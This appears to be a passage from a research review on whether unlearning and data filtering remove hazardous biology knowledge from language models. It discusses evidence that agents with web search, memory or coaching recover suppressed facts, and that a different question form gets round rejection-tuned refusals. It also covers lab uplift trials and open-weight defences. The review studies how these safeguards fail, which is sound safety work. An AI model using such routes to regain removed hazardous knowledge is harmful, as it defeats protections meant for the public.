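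Their tests of general ability can't settle the matter either. The tests covered school and college biology and showed only minor effects, but they excluded MMLU's virology and medical genetics questions because these overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. That is reasonable for measuring side effects on unrelated subjects, but unlearning is most likely to hurt legitimate users in the excluded subjects, as RMU's virology scores showed.

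The word list is imprecise. A published sample of 100 terms includes "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "inactivated vaccine", any two of which would be enough to remove a document. On a labelled test set that included ordinary web pages, the list caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. The team preferred to remove too much rather than too little, and used the classifier to rescue some of the harmless documents.

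A more selective filter protects less but removes far fewer documents. The lightest version the team tried used both stages and removed 0.94% of documents from the first part of training and 2.02% from annealing. EleutherAI reports that the model trained with it scored 29.4% on the fill-in test and 38.0% on the multiple-choice test. This lighter filter achieved about 60% of the strong filter's reduction on each test while removing roughly a ninth as many documents from the first part of training. The model still learned something from the papers the filter missed, but a better classifier might do well while removing a similar number of documents.

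Circuit breaking can also reduce general ability. Together with the strong filter, it lowered scores from 44.9% to 39.5% on MMLU and from 55.8% to 48.0% on a test of everyday common sense. The version with LAT avoided most of this loss, scoring 42.1% and 56.2%.

A filtered model's ability to use documents it is given benefits legitimate users. A provider can't restore removed knowledge for a vetted virologist, but it can give that person's copy of the model access to a restricted database, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. This works only while the provider controls which documents the model can read, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can supply their own.

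### Supplied text and found text

The open-book test gave each model one short passage that was accurate, relevant and certain to contain the answer. O'Brien and colleagues compare this to retrieval that never fails. In ordinary use, a person or a system has to search for the passage first, and the search may instead return pages that are irrelevant, wrong or contradictory.

The difference can be large. Let *r* be the share of questions for which the search finds the right passage, *a* the model's accuracy when it has that passage, and *b* its accuracy when it doesn't. Then

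$$\text{accuracy} = r\,a + (1-r)\,b$$

As an invented example, suppose an unfiltered model gets 88% right with the passage and 45% without it, while a filtered model gets 85% with it and 25% without.

| Invented scores, % | Passage in every case | Passage in 40% of cases | No passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 88 | 62 | 45 |
| Filtered model | 85 | 49 | 25 |
| Gap | 3 | 13 | 20 |

Filtering appears to make almost no difference when retrieval is perfect. When the search usually fails, most of the original gap remains, because the unfiltered model can still use what it learned in training. The formula also favors the filtered model by treating useless passages as harmless, although a model that knows little about a subject may be more easily misled by a page that is wrong.

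An open-book score is therefore better read as an estimate of *a*, the accuracy a model can reach once the right text is in its input, and it provides no information about *r*.

The simple retrieval system described earlier searches with the user's own words, so the quality of the search depends on the user's knowledge, not the model's. WMDP-Bio questions tend to make good searches because experts wrote them in the technical language of the source papers. A novice might not know those terms, so a retrieval system tested on the benchmark will probably look more effective than it would be for a novice.

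O'Brien and colleagues add that when a search tool can find hazardous information, the model probably gives limited extra help, because a person could use the tool directly. This argument is most convincing for their own test if the abstracts make the answers plain to a non-expert. It is less convincing when the relevant text is long, technical or scattered over many papers, and the user needs the model to explain or combine it. It also assumes that the person knows what to search for. An agent can write the searches instead, but then the result depends on whether a model without the biological knowledge can generate useful search terms.

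## Web search and agent scaffolding

In the open-book test, O'Brien and colleagues gave the model the right abstract. An agent starts with only a question and some tools, so it has to find the right page itself. The model decides when to search, what to search for and which result to rely on, and unlearning could interfere with any of these decisions.

### How an agent looks up a fact

Agent scaffolding runs in a loop. The software gives the model a question and a list of tools, and the model writes either an answer or a tool call, such as a search for certain words. The software carries out the call, adds the result to the model's input and lets the model continue. If *x* is the question, each *a* a tool call, each *o* the result that comes back (called an observation) and *y* the final answer, a complete run is

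$$\tau = (x,\ a_1, o_1,\ \dots,\ a_K, o_K,\ y)$$

Suppose a user asks when the WHO was founded, and the model has unlearned the date. Before it can look the date up, the model has to detect that the date is missing. Unlearned models often give fluent wrong answers, and a model that assigns high probability to the wrong year, such as 1952, may answer without searching.

The model then has to write a query. This is easy if the question names the WHO. If the user asks about "the UN body that deals with epidemics", the model has to supply the name, and a model that has lost everything about the WHO might not be able to.

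A model that searches the web for knowledge it has lost also has to judge what it finds. Some pages will date the WHO's founding to 1946, when governments signed its constitution, and others to 1948, when the constitution took effect. A model that has lost this history has to work out from the pages why the dates differ.

Finally, the model has to use the result in its answer. Circuit breaking hindered this step in the open-book test.

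If *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>4</sub> are the chances of getting through each step after the ones before it, the chance of finding and using the answer is

$$P = p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4$$

If a task takes four steps, an agent with a 90% chance of success at each step completes it 66% of the time, but one with a 70% chance at each step completes it 24% of the time. An unlearning method could therefore make an agent much less likely to succeed by weakening each step a little. These completion rates are low estimates, since an agent can search again after a poor result.

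### Public figures and books

*Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest test of unlearned models with tools, though not on biology. The benchmarks were RWKU, which asks about famous people, and the part of MUSE that asks about the Harry Potter books. Chen, Liu and colleagues tested base and unlearned models both alone and as agents, covering all four cells of the four-cell design. The agents could search the web and Wikipedia, open pages, and query a local database on the subject.

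The RWKU score is the share of the words in the correct answer that also appear, in the same order, in the model's reply. If the answer is "Portland, Maine", a reply that mentions only Portland scores 50%. The model gets no answer options, so blind guessing scores close to zero.

The table shows results for NPO, the unlearning method the team tested most widely. Each arrow runs from the score without tools to the score with tools. The last column shows how much of the gap would close if the tools corrected the same fraction of both models' errors.

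| Test and model | Base model | After NPO | Gap | Share closed | Automatic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKU, Qwen-3-4B | 57.7 → 74.6 | 44.6 → 68.6 | 13.1 → 6.0 | 54% | 40% |
| RWKU, Qwen-2.5-7B | 49.3 → 67.6 | 35.1 → 61.7 | 14.2 → 5.9 | 58% | 36% |
| RWKU, Qwen-3-8B | 58.2 → 86.7 | 28.3 → 86.0 | 29.9 → 0.7 | 98% | 68% |
| MUSE, Qwen-3-4B | 37.9 → 43.3 | 9.7 → 29.8 | 28.2 → 13.5 | 52% | 9% |
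| MUSE, Qwen-2.5-7B | 17.7 → 34.9 | 10.0 → 32.9 | 7.7 → 2.0 | 74% | 21% |

Tools closed at least half of the gap in every case, and nearly all of it for Qwen-3-8B. In four of the five rows, the unlearned model with tools beat the base model without them.

The share closed is larger than the automatic share in every row, and there are two simple explanations for this. The team's prompt told the agents to use tools when unsure, and an unlearned model should be unsure more often, so it would search more. Also, unlearning removed facts that the base model had learned. Many of these are probably repeated across the web, which makes them easier to find than the obscure facts the base model never knew. The agents might also have been recalling suppressed facts, but that is a less simple explanation.

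The agent software adds tools and changes the prompt, so Chen and colleagues also ran Qwen-3-4B in the same software with the tools switched off. The base model's RWKU score rose from 57.7 to 62.2, but the unlearned model's rose only from 44.6 to 45.8. The new prompt therefore recovered almost nothing by itself, and the other 22.8 points of the unlearned model's gain came with the tools. With these scores as the baseline instead, the tools shrank the gap between the two models from 16.4 points to 6.0, a 63% reduction.

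Some of the gain with tools still comes from the model's own recall. One test question is about the birthplace of Stephen King but gives only his surname and the themes of his stories. Without tools, the unlearned model answered that Robert Louis Stevenson was born in Edinburgh. As an agent, it ran a search that turned up nothing useful and then correctly answered Portland, Maine, "based on general knowledge". NPO had evidently suppressed that fact without removing it. The paper doesn't report how many answers came from the weights, although its logs would allow a count.

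In three of the paper's five worked examples, the base model without tools also got the question wrong. For instance, it named Robert Bloch as the author of *The Lurking Fear and Other Stories*, which is by H. P. Lovecraft. When the unlearned agent looks up Lovecraft's name, it hasn't regained lost knowledge, because the base model couldn't give the answer either.

Feng, Xu and colleagues warn in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests of unlearning add substantial new information to the model. Web search clearly does this, so most of the gain in the table is irrelevant if the only question is whether NPO removed facts from the weights.

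Chen and colleagues instead consider a provider that must keep an answer from appearing at all, perhaps for copyright reasons, and that can't control which tools other people attach to the model once its weights are public. That provider doesn't care whether the answer came from the weights or from Wikipedia. Someone worried about hazardous biology is in much the same position.

The tests make searching unusually easy because one local database holds passages from the Harry Potter books and the other holds summaries about famous people. This makes the results closer to the open-book test than results from searching the open web would be. When the team replaced several search tools with similar ones, the NPO agent's RWKU score fell only from 68.6 to 64.0, but the replacements they describe were for web services, not the local databases.

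### Unlearning methods that kept their gap

NPO may not be typical of unlearning methods. On RWKU with Qwen-3-4B, the team also tested gradient ascent, direct preference optimization (DPO) and rejection tuning. DPO trains the model to prefer false answers to the real ones, and rejection tuning trains it to reply that it doesn't know. The last column covers only RWKU's plain-language questions, not its fill-in-the-blank or adversarial ones.

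| Method | All questions | Gap to base model | Plain questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 57.7 → 74.6 | | 55.2 → 79.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 45.8 → 61.1 | 11.9 → 13.5 | 38.1 → 39.8 |
| DPO | 51.1 → 67.1 | 6.6 → 7.5 | 56.9 → 74.8 |
| Rejection tuning | 42.9 → 67.5 | 14.8 → 7.1 | 35.9 → 41.7 |
| NPO | 44.6 → 68.6 | 13.1 → 6.0 | 27.5 → 78.3 |

Tools raised the overall score by at least 15 points after every method, but they narrowed the gap only for NPO and rejection tuning. The gap grew slightly for gradient ascent and DPO, though the paper gives no margins of error, so increases of one or two points may be noise. Reporting only the unlearned models' gains would have made all four methods look equally easy to undo.

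The differences are larger on the plain questions. NPO lowered the score on them the most, and tools brought it back to within two points of the base model's. After gradient ascent, tools added less than two points. After rejection tuning they added about six, even though the same model reached 73.2 on fill-in-the-blank questions, well above the base model's 62.5. This is probably because rejection tuning had taught the model to answer direct questions with "I don't know", and it kept doing so instead of searching. If so, the unlearning stopped the agent from searching for only one form of question, and a user could get round it by asking in another form.

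### How often unlearned agents search

Chen and colleagues found that unlearning generally made agents use tools more often on questions about people the models had been trained to forget. After NPO, Qwen-3-4B used a tool on 76.6% of these questions. The paper plots the base model's rate but doesn't give the exact figure.

It is sensible for a model to search more when it recognises that it has lost a fact, but this works against the developer's aim of removing the knowledge. If unlearning makes a model less sure of its answers without stopping it from searching, removing a subject more thoroughly will make the agent look it up more often.

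The NPO agent still answered about a quarter of the questions without searching. When the team instructed it to search before every answer, its score rose from 68.6 to 89.9. More searching alone would explain this 21-point rise only if nearly every newly searched question went from no credit to full credit, so the instruction probably also made the agent rely more on what it found. The team didn't give the base model the same instruction, so we can't tell whether a gap between the two remained. Four other instructions that forced a search changed the score by between −6 and +12 points, so the effect also depends on how the agent has to use the results.

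NPO doesn't seem to have damaged the model's general ability to use tools. On 40 unrelated tasks with unfamiliar tools, such as a flight-booking system and a spreadsheet editor, the base model got 80% right and the NPO model got 92.5%. The difference of five tasks could be due to chance.

### When tools made the scores worse

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Agents Truly Forget?* that search lowered the scores of every unlearned model they tested. Their benchmark, AUBench, uses an existing set of 4,000 questions about 200 made-up authors, so a model can know about these authors only from the researchers' own training or from documents.

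The team started with versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B trained on all the authors. They made each model unlearn ten authors, covered by 200 questions, with each of three methods (GradDiff, NPO and KL minimization), which produced six unlearned models. KL minimization lowers the probability of the unwanted answers while keeping the model's predictions on other text close to the original's. The team tested the unlearned models with a tool that searches a fixed set of local pages, with a memory store whose notes the software adds to the prompt, and with both.

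| Setting | Average of six models, forgotten authors | Average of six models, retained authors | Qwen with KL, forgotten authors | Qwen with KL, retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 29.7 | 34.9 | 16.8 | 19.1 |
| With memory | 33.7 | 56.8 | 30.1 | 48.8 |
| With search | 12.9 | 17.3 | 14.9 | 18.7 |
| With both | 20.6 | 39.8 | 36.9 | 63.0 |

With search, the average score on the forgotten authors fell from 29.7 to 12.9. The score on the retained authors also halved. Because the agents got worse at answering questions about both groups, the drop on the forgotten authors does not show successful forgetting.

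Lin and colleagues also tested the base models only without memory or tools, so nobody can calculate what share of the gap these additions closed. If search would have halved the base models' scores too, the problem lies in the tool or the prompt, not the unlearning. The fall in scores on the retained authors suggests that this is at least part of the explanation.

### Empty and misleading answers

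Many of Qwen's answers with search were blank, and a blank answer scores zero. The table shows Qwen's results on the forgotten authors. The last column is the score divided by the share of answers that weren't blank.

| Qwen3-8B | Alone | With search | Blank answers, % | Score on answers that weren't blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 20.9 | 4.1 | 58.0 | 9.8 |
| KL minimization | 16.8 | 14.9 | 24.5 | 19.7 |
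| NPO | 21.9 | 10.7 | 29.0 | 15.1 |

Blank answers explain all of the fall in scores after KL minimization and part of it after the other two methods. They don't explain Llama's results, because Llama never left an answer blank when it had the search tool. After GradDiff and KL minimization, it searched on 96% of the questions about forgotten authors, and its scores still fell from above 40 to below 17.

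Lin and colleagues suggest that what remained in Llama's weights conflicted with what the search returned. The scoring could also be responsible. It uses F1, which compares the words in the reply with the words in the reference answer:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{words in common}}{\text{words in reply} + \text{words in reference}}$$

In the fictional lighthouse example, the reference answer is "The lighthouse at Marrowby was first lit in 1871", which has nine words. An agent that looks up the date and replies "1871" scores 2/10, or 20%. A model that repeats the sentence with the wrong year scores 16/18, or 89%. The models had trained on full-sentence answers, so they would tend to score well when working alone, even with the facts wrong, and badly when they gave a short answer from a web page.

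In the paper's one published example, Qwen with search answered a question about an author called Raven Marais by describing a different author, Simon Makoni. That answer scored 16.9%. The three Llama models with search averaged between 14.5% and 16.9%, so those agents may have found nothing useful.

### Whether the answers were there to find

It isn't clear that the AUBench agents could have found the forgotten facts. Lin and colleagues state in one caption that the memory store and the searchable pages contain no record of the forgotten authors, but elsewhere they describe building the pages from the profiles of all 200 authors. If the caption is right, the search tool could not have supplied the answers, and the experiment doesn't test recovery through search. If the pages did cover all 200 authors, the answers were available and the agents failed to use them.

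The results are mixed. Memory raised the average score by 22 points for the retained authors but by only 4 for the forgotten ones, as we'd expect if the memory store had no notes on the forgotten authors. But in the Raven Marais example, which is about a forgotten author, the model with memory correctly said that the author's mother was a zoologist, while the same model without memory didn't mention her.

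One agent, Qwen after KL minimization with both memory and search, did seem to regain a lot. Its score on the forgotten authors rose from 16.8 to 36.9. Searching can't be the cause, because the agent called the search tool on only one of the 200 questions. Memory is a better candidate, since it raised the score to 30.1 without any search tool. The further rise to 36.9 is odd given how little the agent searched, but perhaps the longer prompt changed how the model phrased its answers. A good part of the improvement was probably general, since the score on the retained authors rose even more, from 19.1 to 63.0.

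Unlearning may also have changed how readily these models search. After NPO, Llama called the tool on 41.5% of the questions about forgotten authors and 48.5% of the other questions, about half as often as after the other two methods. If NPO caused this, it made the model search less on every subject, whereas Chen and colleagues found extra searching on forgotten subjects. We can't check this without a base model that has the tool.

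Lin and colleagues accept that the low scores on retained authors limit what their results show about recovery through tools. AUBench is good evidence that problems with an agent test can look like forgetting, but it does little to show that an agent with search cannot recover unlearned knowledge.

### The missing test on biology

No published study appears to have given an unlearned model live internet access, a literature search tool or agent scaffolding and tested it on hazardous biology questions. No preliminary report of a gain from these tools seems to exist either. The evidence about unlearned agents comes from tests involving celebrities, novels and invented authors.

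The direct tests on biology have used only prompts and further training. Jang and colleagues reworded the WMDP-Bio questions but gave the models no tools. The LessWrong post *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* describes a project on six models that had unlearned WMDP-Bio, apparently also without tools. When the researchers checked the recovered answers, only 40% to 47% seemed genuine, and the rest came with contradictory reasoning or gibberish. An agent's score on biology would need the same kind of check, with somebody reading the logs to see where each answer came from.

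The nearest case involves filtering training data instead of unlearning. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company removed some hazardous biology and chemistry from the training data of these two open-weight models, then tested them on biology with web browsing on. It blocked a list of websites, used a classifier to flag possible cheating, and had people review every flagged run. These are good controls against leaked answers. But OpenAI compared the models with other companies' models and its own earlier ones, not with an unfiltered copy, so the results don't measure how much of the filter's effect browsing undid.

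*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that browsing substantially improves scores on biology-risk tests. It also reports that roughly halving some of the biology training data left gpt-oss about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. There may therefore have been little lost knowledge for browsing to restore.

### What may carry over to biology

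Searching is a general skill, and nothing suggests that it fails when the subject is biology. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model could use an abstract on a subject it had hardly seen in training, so filtered models, at least, should be able to use what they find.

WMDP-Bio would also be a fairly easy test for an agent, because its questions come from published papers and are worded technically enough to work well as search queries. A large gain would not be surprising, especially for a filtered model or one unlearned with NPO. On the open web, though, some of that gain would come from finding copies of the benchmark.

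Outside the benchmark, specialist biology should be harder to find by searching than facts about a novelist. Hundreds of web pages give Stephen King's birthplace in one plain sentence, but a laboratory result may appear in a single paper, perhaps behind a paywall and in words that a general search engine doesn't match well. Search would then find the right passage less often and close less of the original gap between the models.

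The amount of forgetting differs too. A model that has forgotten ten authors still has general knowledge about authors and what people usually ask about them, but one that has lost a large part of virology may be unable to identify the right search terms, or to recognize that what it needs has a name. The biology it retains could help somewhat. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) argues that models can rebuild removed capabilities by recombining harmless knowledge, and an agent could use the same knowledge to move from a general article to a specialist one.

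Scientific questions can also require more careful reading than RWKU questions. The answer to an RWKU question is usually a name or a place that the agent can copy, but a scientific answer may depend on comparing several experiments or noticing that a later paper contradicts an earlier one. People seem to benefit from a model that knows the subject when they do this kind of work. Scale Labs, working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and two universities, found that novices with language models consistently did better on complex biology tasks than novices with only internet search. The study wasn't about unlearning, but it suggests that web access doesn't fully replace a knowledgeable assistant. An agent that has unlearned biology might also make poorer use of the web.

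Scaffolding can include a second model as well as a search engine. In an experiment on teaching, *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) had one language model coach an unlearned one over several rounds of conversation. The unlearned model improved, though the coach may have given it the missing facts. For hazardous biology, the coach would need the relevant knowledge and would have to discuss it without refusing. Anyone with such a model would have little use for the unlearned one.

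The biggest obstacle to applying the agent results to biology may be that neither Chen and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues tested RMU or circuit breaking. The methods they tested mostly train a model not to produce certain answers, so it can still copy those answers from a web page. RMU should also disrupt how the model reads search results on the removed subject.

An RMU agent might therefore write a reasonable first query, open a relevant paper and then fail at every later step. If so, RMU would resist web search much better than NPO does, but the agent would be just as useless to a legitimate biologist. Both predictions could be tested with harmless virology papers, without asking the model any hazardous questions.

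## What regained benchmark points say about real-world risk

If an agent with web search won back all the WMDP-Bio points that a model had lost through unlearning, it would have shown that it can pick the right answers to written questions about published biology. Doing harm takes a good deal more than that. There are four different abilities involved:

- answering multiple-choice questions, where the right answer is on the page
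- answering open questions, where the model has to produce the answer itself
- planning work, which includes choosing methods and software and working out why something failed
- carrying the work out in a laboratory, with real equipment and materials

WMDP-Bio measures only the first of these four abilities, even when an agent searches the web before answering, because the test is still multiple-choice. Knowledge also helps with the other three, so a regained score is indirectly relevant to them.

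### Agents that plan and use software

Scores usually fall as a test gets closer to real work. *LABBench2* (2026) is a harder successor to LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology research. It asks for open answers and uses more realistic settings, where a model may have to find a source or work with a file. Every model was less accurate than on the older test, by 26% to 46%. The new version changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from removing the answer options.

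In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026), Lee, Worland and colleagues at the research organisation RAND tested one part of planning, choosing a specialised biology program for a given job. They gave web access to seven models released between February and April 2026, three of them open-weight. On 32 questions that described the job in general terms, six of the seven models scored above 80% when they could choose from a list of 53 programs, and all seven did slightly worse without the list. On 29 questions that described a specific design goal, many scores were between roughly 30% and 70%. Refusals explain some of the drop, and the two sets contained different questions, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse on the second set.

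The team then gave the agents the code for two of these programs and asked for a simple demonstration of each. Many agents succeeded in a good share of their attempts, but few succeeded every time, and failures often came from a single data-handling mistake. Adding biological detail to the prompt helped with one of the easier tasks, made no consistent difference to others, and coincided with worse results on one. If the agents had mainly lacked biological knowledge, the extra detail should have helped more. General skill with code and data, which unlearning is supposed to leave intact, may therefore limit performance on these tasks more than biological knowledge does. The results only suggest this, because Lee and colleagues didn't remove any knowledge from the models. They also had no human comparison and didn't run the agents without tools.

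*ABC-Bench* (2026) reports stronger results on tasks that combine biology with programming. The leading agents matched or beat human experts, and in one demonstration a model wrote and ran instructions that made a laboratory robot complete a real experiment. The scores exclude every task that a model refused, so they show what the models can do, not what an ordinary user would get from them. *ABC-Bench* also argues that question-and-answer tests, including WMDP, show that models have expert knowledge but not that they can use it in multi-step work. Lee and colleagues similarly list WMDP among the knowledge tests that "generally have low external validity to assessing risk".

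A newer benchmark, which OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced in November 2026, is a little closer to laboratory work. Its 100 tasks require an agent to interpret raw data from routine experiments, but not to carry out the experiments itself.

None of these studies used unlearned models. They show what tools and scaffolding add to a model that knows biology. An unlearned model might gain more from the same tools, or much less.

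### A randomised trial in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help beginners in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on five tasks modelled on virology work, over 39 four-hour sessions. The team randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone. The other 77 could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. Participants received goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed their work didn't know which group it came from.

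The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of those without them (6.6%).

We can't learn much from this comparison because so few people finished. The team had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but only 6.6% of the internet group finished. If the models had doubled the odds of finishing, which would have raised completion to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the difference.

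The other results lean towards a small benefit. The group with language models had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that the team tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplies a novice's chance of completing a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). If 20% of novices could complete a task with the internet alone, the estimate implies that about 28% could with language models, with an interval from 15% to 52%. The interval includes no effect, but they estimated an 85.5% probability of some benefit. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

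### Unskilled hands or bad advice

The models in the trial had done very well on biology benchmarks, but their effect was small. A common explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up by doing something or watching it done. This fits the participants' reports, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

The models also often recommended the wrong materials on one task. Participants with models submitted their first requests sooner than the others but got them right about equally often. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports, from an analysis of the participants' conversations, that the models frequently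 gave incorrect advice, so a lack of practical skill was not the only barrier. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

If lack of manual skill was the main obstacle, a model's knowledge of biology makes little difference in the laboratory, and removing that knowledge makes little difference either. If bad advice was the main obstacle, a model with accurate knowledge could be far more useful than the ones in the trial, and unlearning might prevent that. The new analysis makes the second explanation more plausible. But nobody has shown that better advice helps more beginners finish the work, and no second laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

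The biosecurity researchers Jia, Bostock and Mak also argue, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, that people put too much trust in this barrier because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. They base this on their own and their colleagues' laboratory experience. The trial gives them some support, since 55% of the internet group succeeded at one task that specialists had expected to be hard without a mentor. But fewer than 7% of that group finished the core sequence in eight weeks, even though they were given an equipped laboratory and materials. Inexperience was a large obstacle over that period, though a determined person might have longer.

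### How much help unlearning could take away

The trial bears on unlearning only indirectly. All of its models still had their biological knowledge, and both groups had the internet, so it measured what a knowledgeable model adds to web access. To find out what unlearning prevents, researchers would need a third group with an unlearned model and the same web access. Write *p* for the success rate in each group. Then

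$$\text{share of uplift removed} = \frac{p_{\text{base model}} - p_{\text{unlearned model}}}{p_{\text{base model}} - p_{\text{internet only}}}$$

"Uplift" usually means the improvement that a model gives its user. Unlearning can remove at most the uplift from the base model, unless the unlearned model is worse than no model, as it might be if it gave confident wrong answers. On the main measure in the laboratory trial, people with models did slightly worse than people without them, so there was no measured uplift for unlearning to remove.

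Models clearly give beginners some uplift on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the novice study by Scale Labs and SecureBio, which used eight sets of biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. After statistical adjustment, the beginners' accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with both the internet and models. No study has included a group of beginners with an unlearned model, but if such a group had scored a hypothetical 11% here, unlearning would have removed about half of the uplift.

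The study's headline figure, that beginners with models were "4.16 times more accurate", is a ratio of odds. The ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.4. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares the 4.16 with the laboratory trial's result and suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. That is probably right, but the two studies had different participants and tasks, and the trial's 1.42 is a ratio of success rates, not odds.

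Refusals seem to have removed little of the uplift. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. Some may have had trouble without mentioning it, but the figure gives developers some reason to consider removing knowledge as well as training models to refuse.

A laboratory trial of unlearning would have to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 28% on a single task, a trial needs about 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Unlearning would usually account for only part of that rise, so its effect would be even harder to detect. Luca Righetti, who helped to run Hong and colleagues' trial, writes in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that it cost $1.9 million. He adds that most of the costs are fixed, so letting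 the participants use an additional model is cheap. Adding a group is more expensive, because somebody has to recruit and supervise it.

Righetti also warns that such trials may understate what models can do in the real world, since participants are still learning to use them and other developers may later build better tools around them. This trial also covered only beginners. An expert could give an unlearned agent the technical terms it no longer knows, which would make unlearning less effective, but an expert also needs the model's knowledge less.

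Laboratory success is also different from risk to the public. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found that models made beginners five times as successful. These estimates are opinions, but they suggest that informed people don't expect the danger to rise in proportion to laboratory success, let alone to benchmark scores.

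### If the information is already online

One simple argument is that unlearning achieves little because the hazardous information is on the internet, where a model that has lost it, or a person who has no model, can look it up. The Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* states the premise in passing when it describes recipes for biological agents as widely available. O'Brien and colleagues make a narrower version of the argument when they note that a person could use the search tool directly.

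The argument assumes that the information is public, that a newcomer to the subject or an agent that has unlearned it can find and understand it, and that nobody will notice the search in time to intervene. Critics have a reply to each premise, but only one of the replies has much evidence.

One reply is that finding, judging and combining sources takes skill. Zhang and colleagues' control group tests this well, because the beginners in it could use the whole web except AI tools. The table shows average scores, in per cent, on four of the tests. The experts could also use the web but not language models, and blank cells mean there was no expert score to compare.

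| Test | Beginners, internet only | Beginners with models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1 | 27.7 | 22.2 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4 | 41.3 | 31.0 |
| A coding task from ABC-Bench | 16.7 | 77.8 | |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2 | 53.4 | |

On the first two tests, experts scored three or four times as high as beginners with the same internet access, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. So putting information online is not enough to make it usable by someone without training. Even the experts got most of the questions wrong, which suggests that some answers were not on the web in any form they could find quickly.

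The beginners with models did much better than those without, which also refutes the strongest version of the argument, that a model adds nothing to a web browser.

The fourth test was an exception. Zhang and colleagues gave the participants the main scientific paper behind the task, and the two groups scored about the same. The team suspects that this turned a literature search into a reading exercise. If so, the models had been helping mostly with finding the right source, the step that the open-book test in *Deep Ignorance* left out. The evidence for this is thin, though, because the team accidentally omitted a required part of the instructions to participants, some models refused to help, and the models had to find the paper for themselves.

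It is harder to tell how much of the benefit came from judging sources. Zhang and colleagues had a language model classify the participants' written answers, and it found corrections of major errors 37 percentage points more often in answers written with AI help. The size of this effect is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 6 to 67 points. An effect in this direction is plausible, and a model that had unlearned the subject would presumably be worse at spotting errors in it.

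The points above concern people who search for themselves, but an agent can search for them and may do it better. On LAB-Bench, language models working alone scored 60.5%, compared with 42.2% for beginners using models, and Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on most of the tests where they could compare the two. A beginner's lack of skill is therefore much weaker protection when the beginner has a capable agent than when they have only a browser. For unlearning, the risk depends on whether an agent that has lost the biology keeps enough skill to search for it. The unlearned agents that looked up celebrities and novels did keep enough skill, but nobody has tested this on biology.

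Another reply is that some of the material is hard to find, or that researchers have decided not to publish it. This is plausible, but none of the studies measures how much hazardous information fits that description or how often an agent can get to it. WMDP-Bio can't be used to measure this, because its writers drew on published papers. The private WMDP questions wouldn't help either, because reviewers withheld them for being sensitive rather than obscure.

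The last reply is that a search leaves a trace. A model that answers from its weights on the user's own computer leaves no record with any outside company, while a model that has to search sends queries to a search engine or database, where somebody could notice them. If unlearning forces users to search, it may therefore help even when the search succeeds. The uplift studies don't test this. Hong and colleagues recorded their participants' searches, but on devices they had supplied and with the participants' consent. Picking out a few dangerous queries from the ordinary traffic of biologists and students is much harder, and a user who has downloaded a collection of papers along with an open-weight model doesn't need to send any queries.

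## Defences that cover tools as well as weights

Whoever runs a language model decides which tools it can use. When a company serves a model through its own website or programming interface, every question, retrieved page and answer passes through the company's computers. The company can exclude sites from the search, discard a page before the model reads it, block an answer or close an account. A business customer may connect its own search tool, but the company still sees what that tool returns because the model receives that text as input.

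The developer of an open-weight model gives up these controls on release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that after release the company cannot add protections or revoke access, and that other businesses may have to rebuild the protections that surround its hosted models. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data, but it also trained both models to search the web and open pages, and published basic software for doing so. The smaller model runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

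Only protections in the weights can survive such a release. Chen and colleagues therefore tried to train unlearned models not to look up or repeat the knowledge that had been removed.

### Training an agent not to recover an answer

Their method, agentic tool unlearning, begins with an ordinary unlearning method such as NPO. The agents that regained so much with tools had been through this stage only. The new second stage uses reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. It works as follows:

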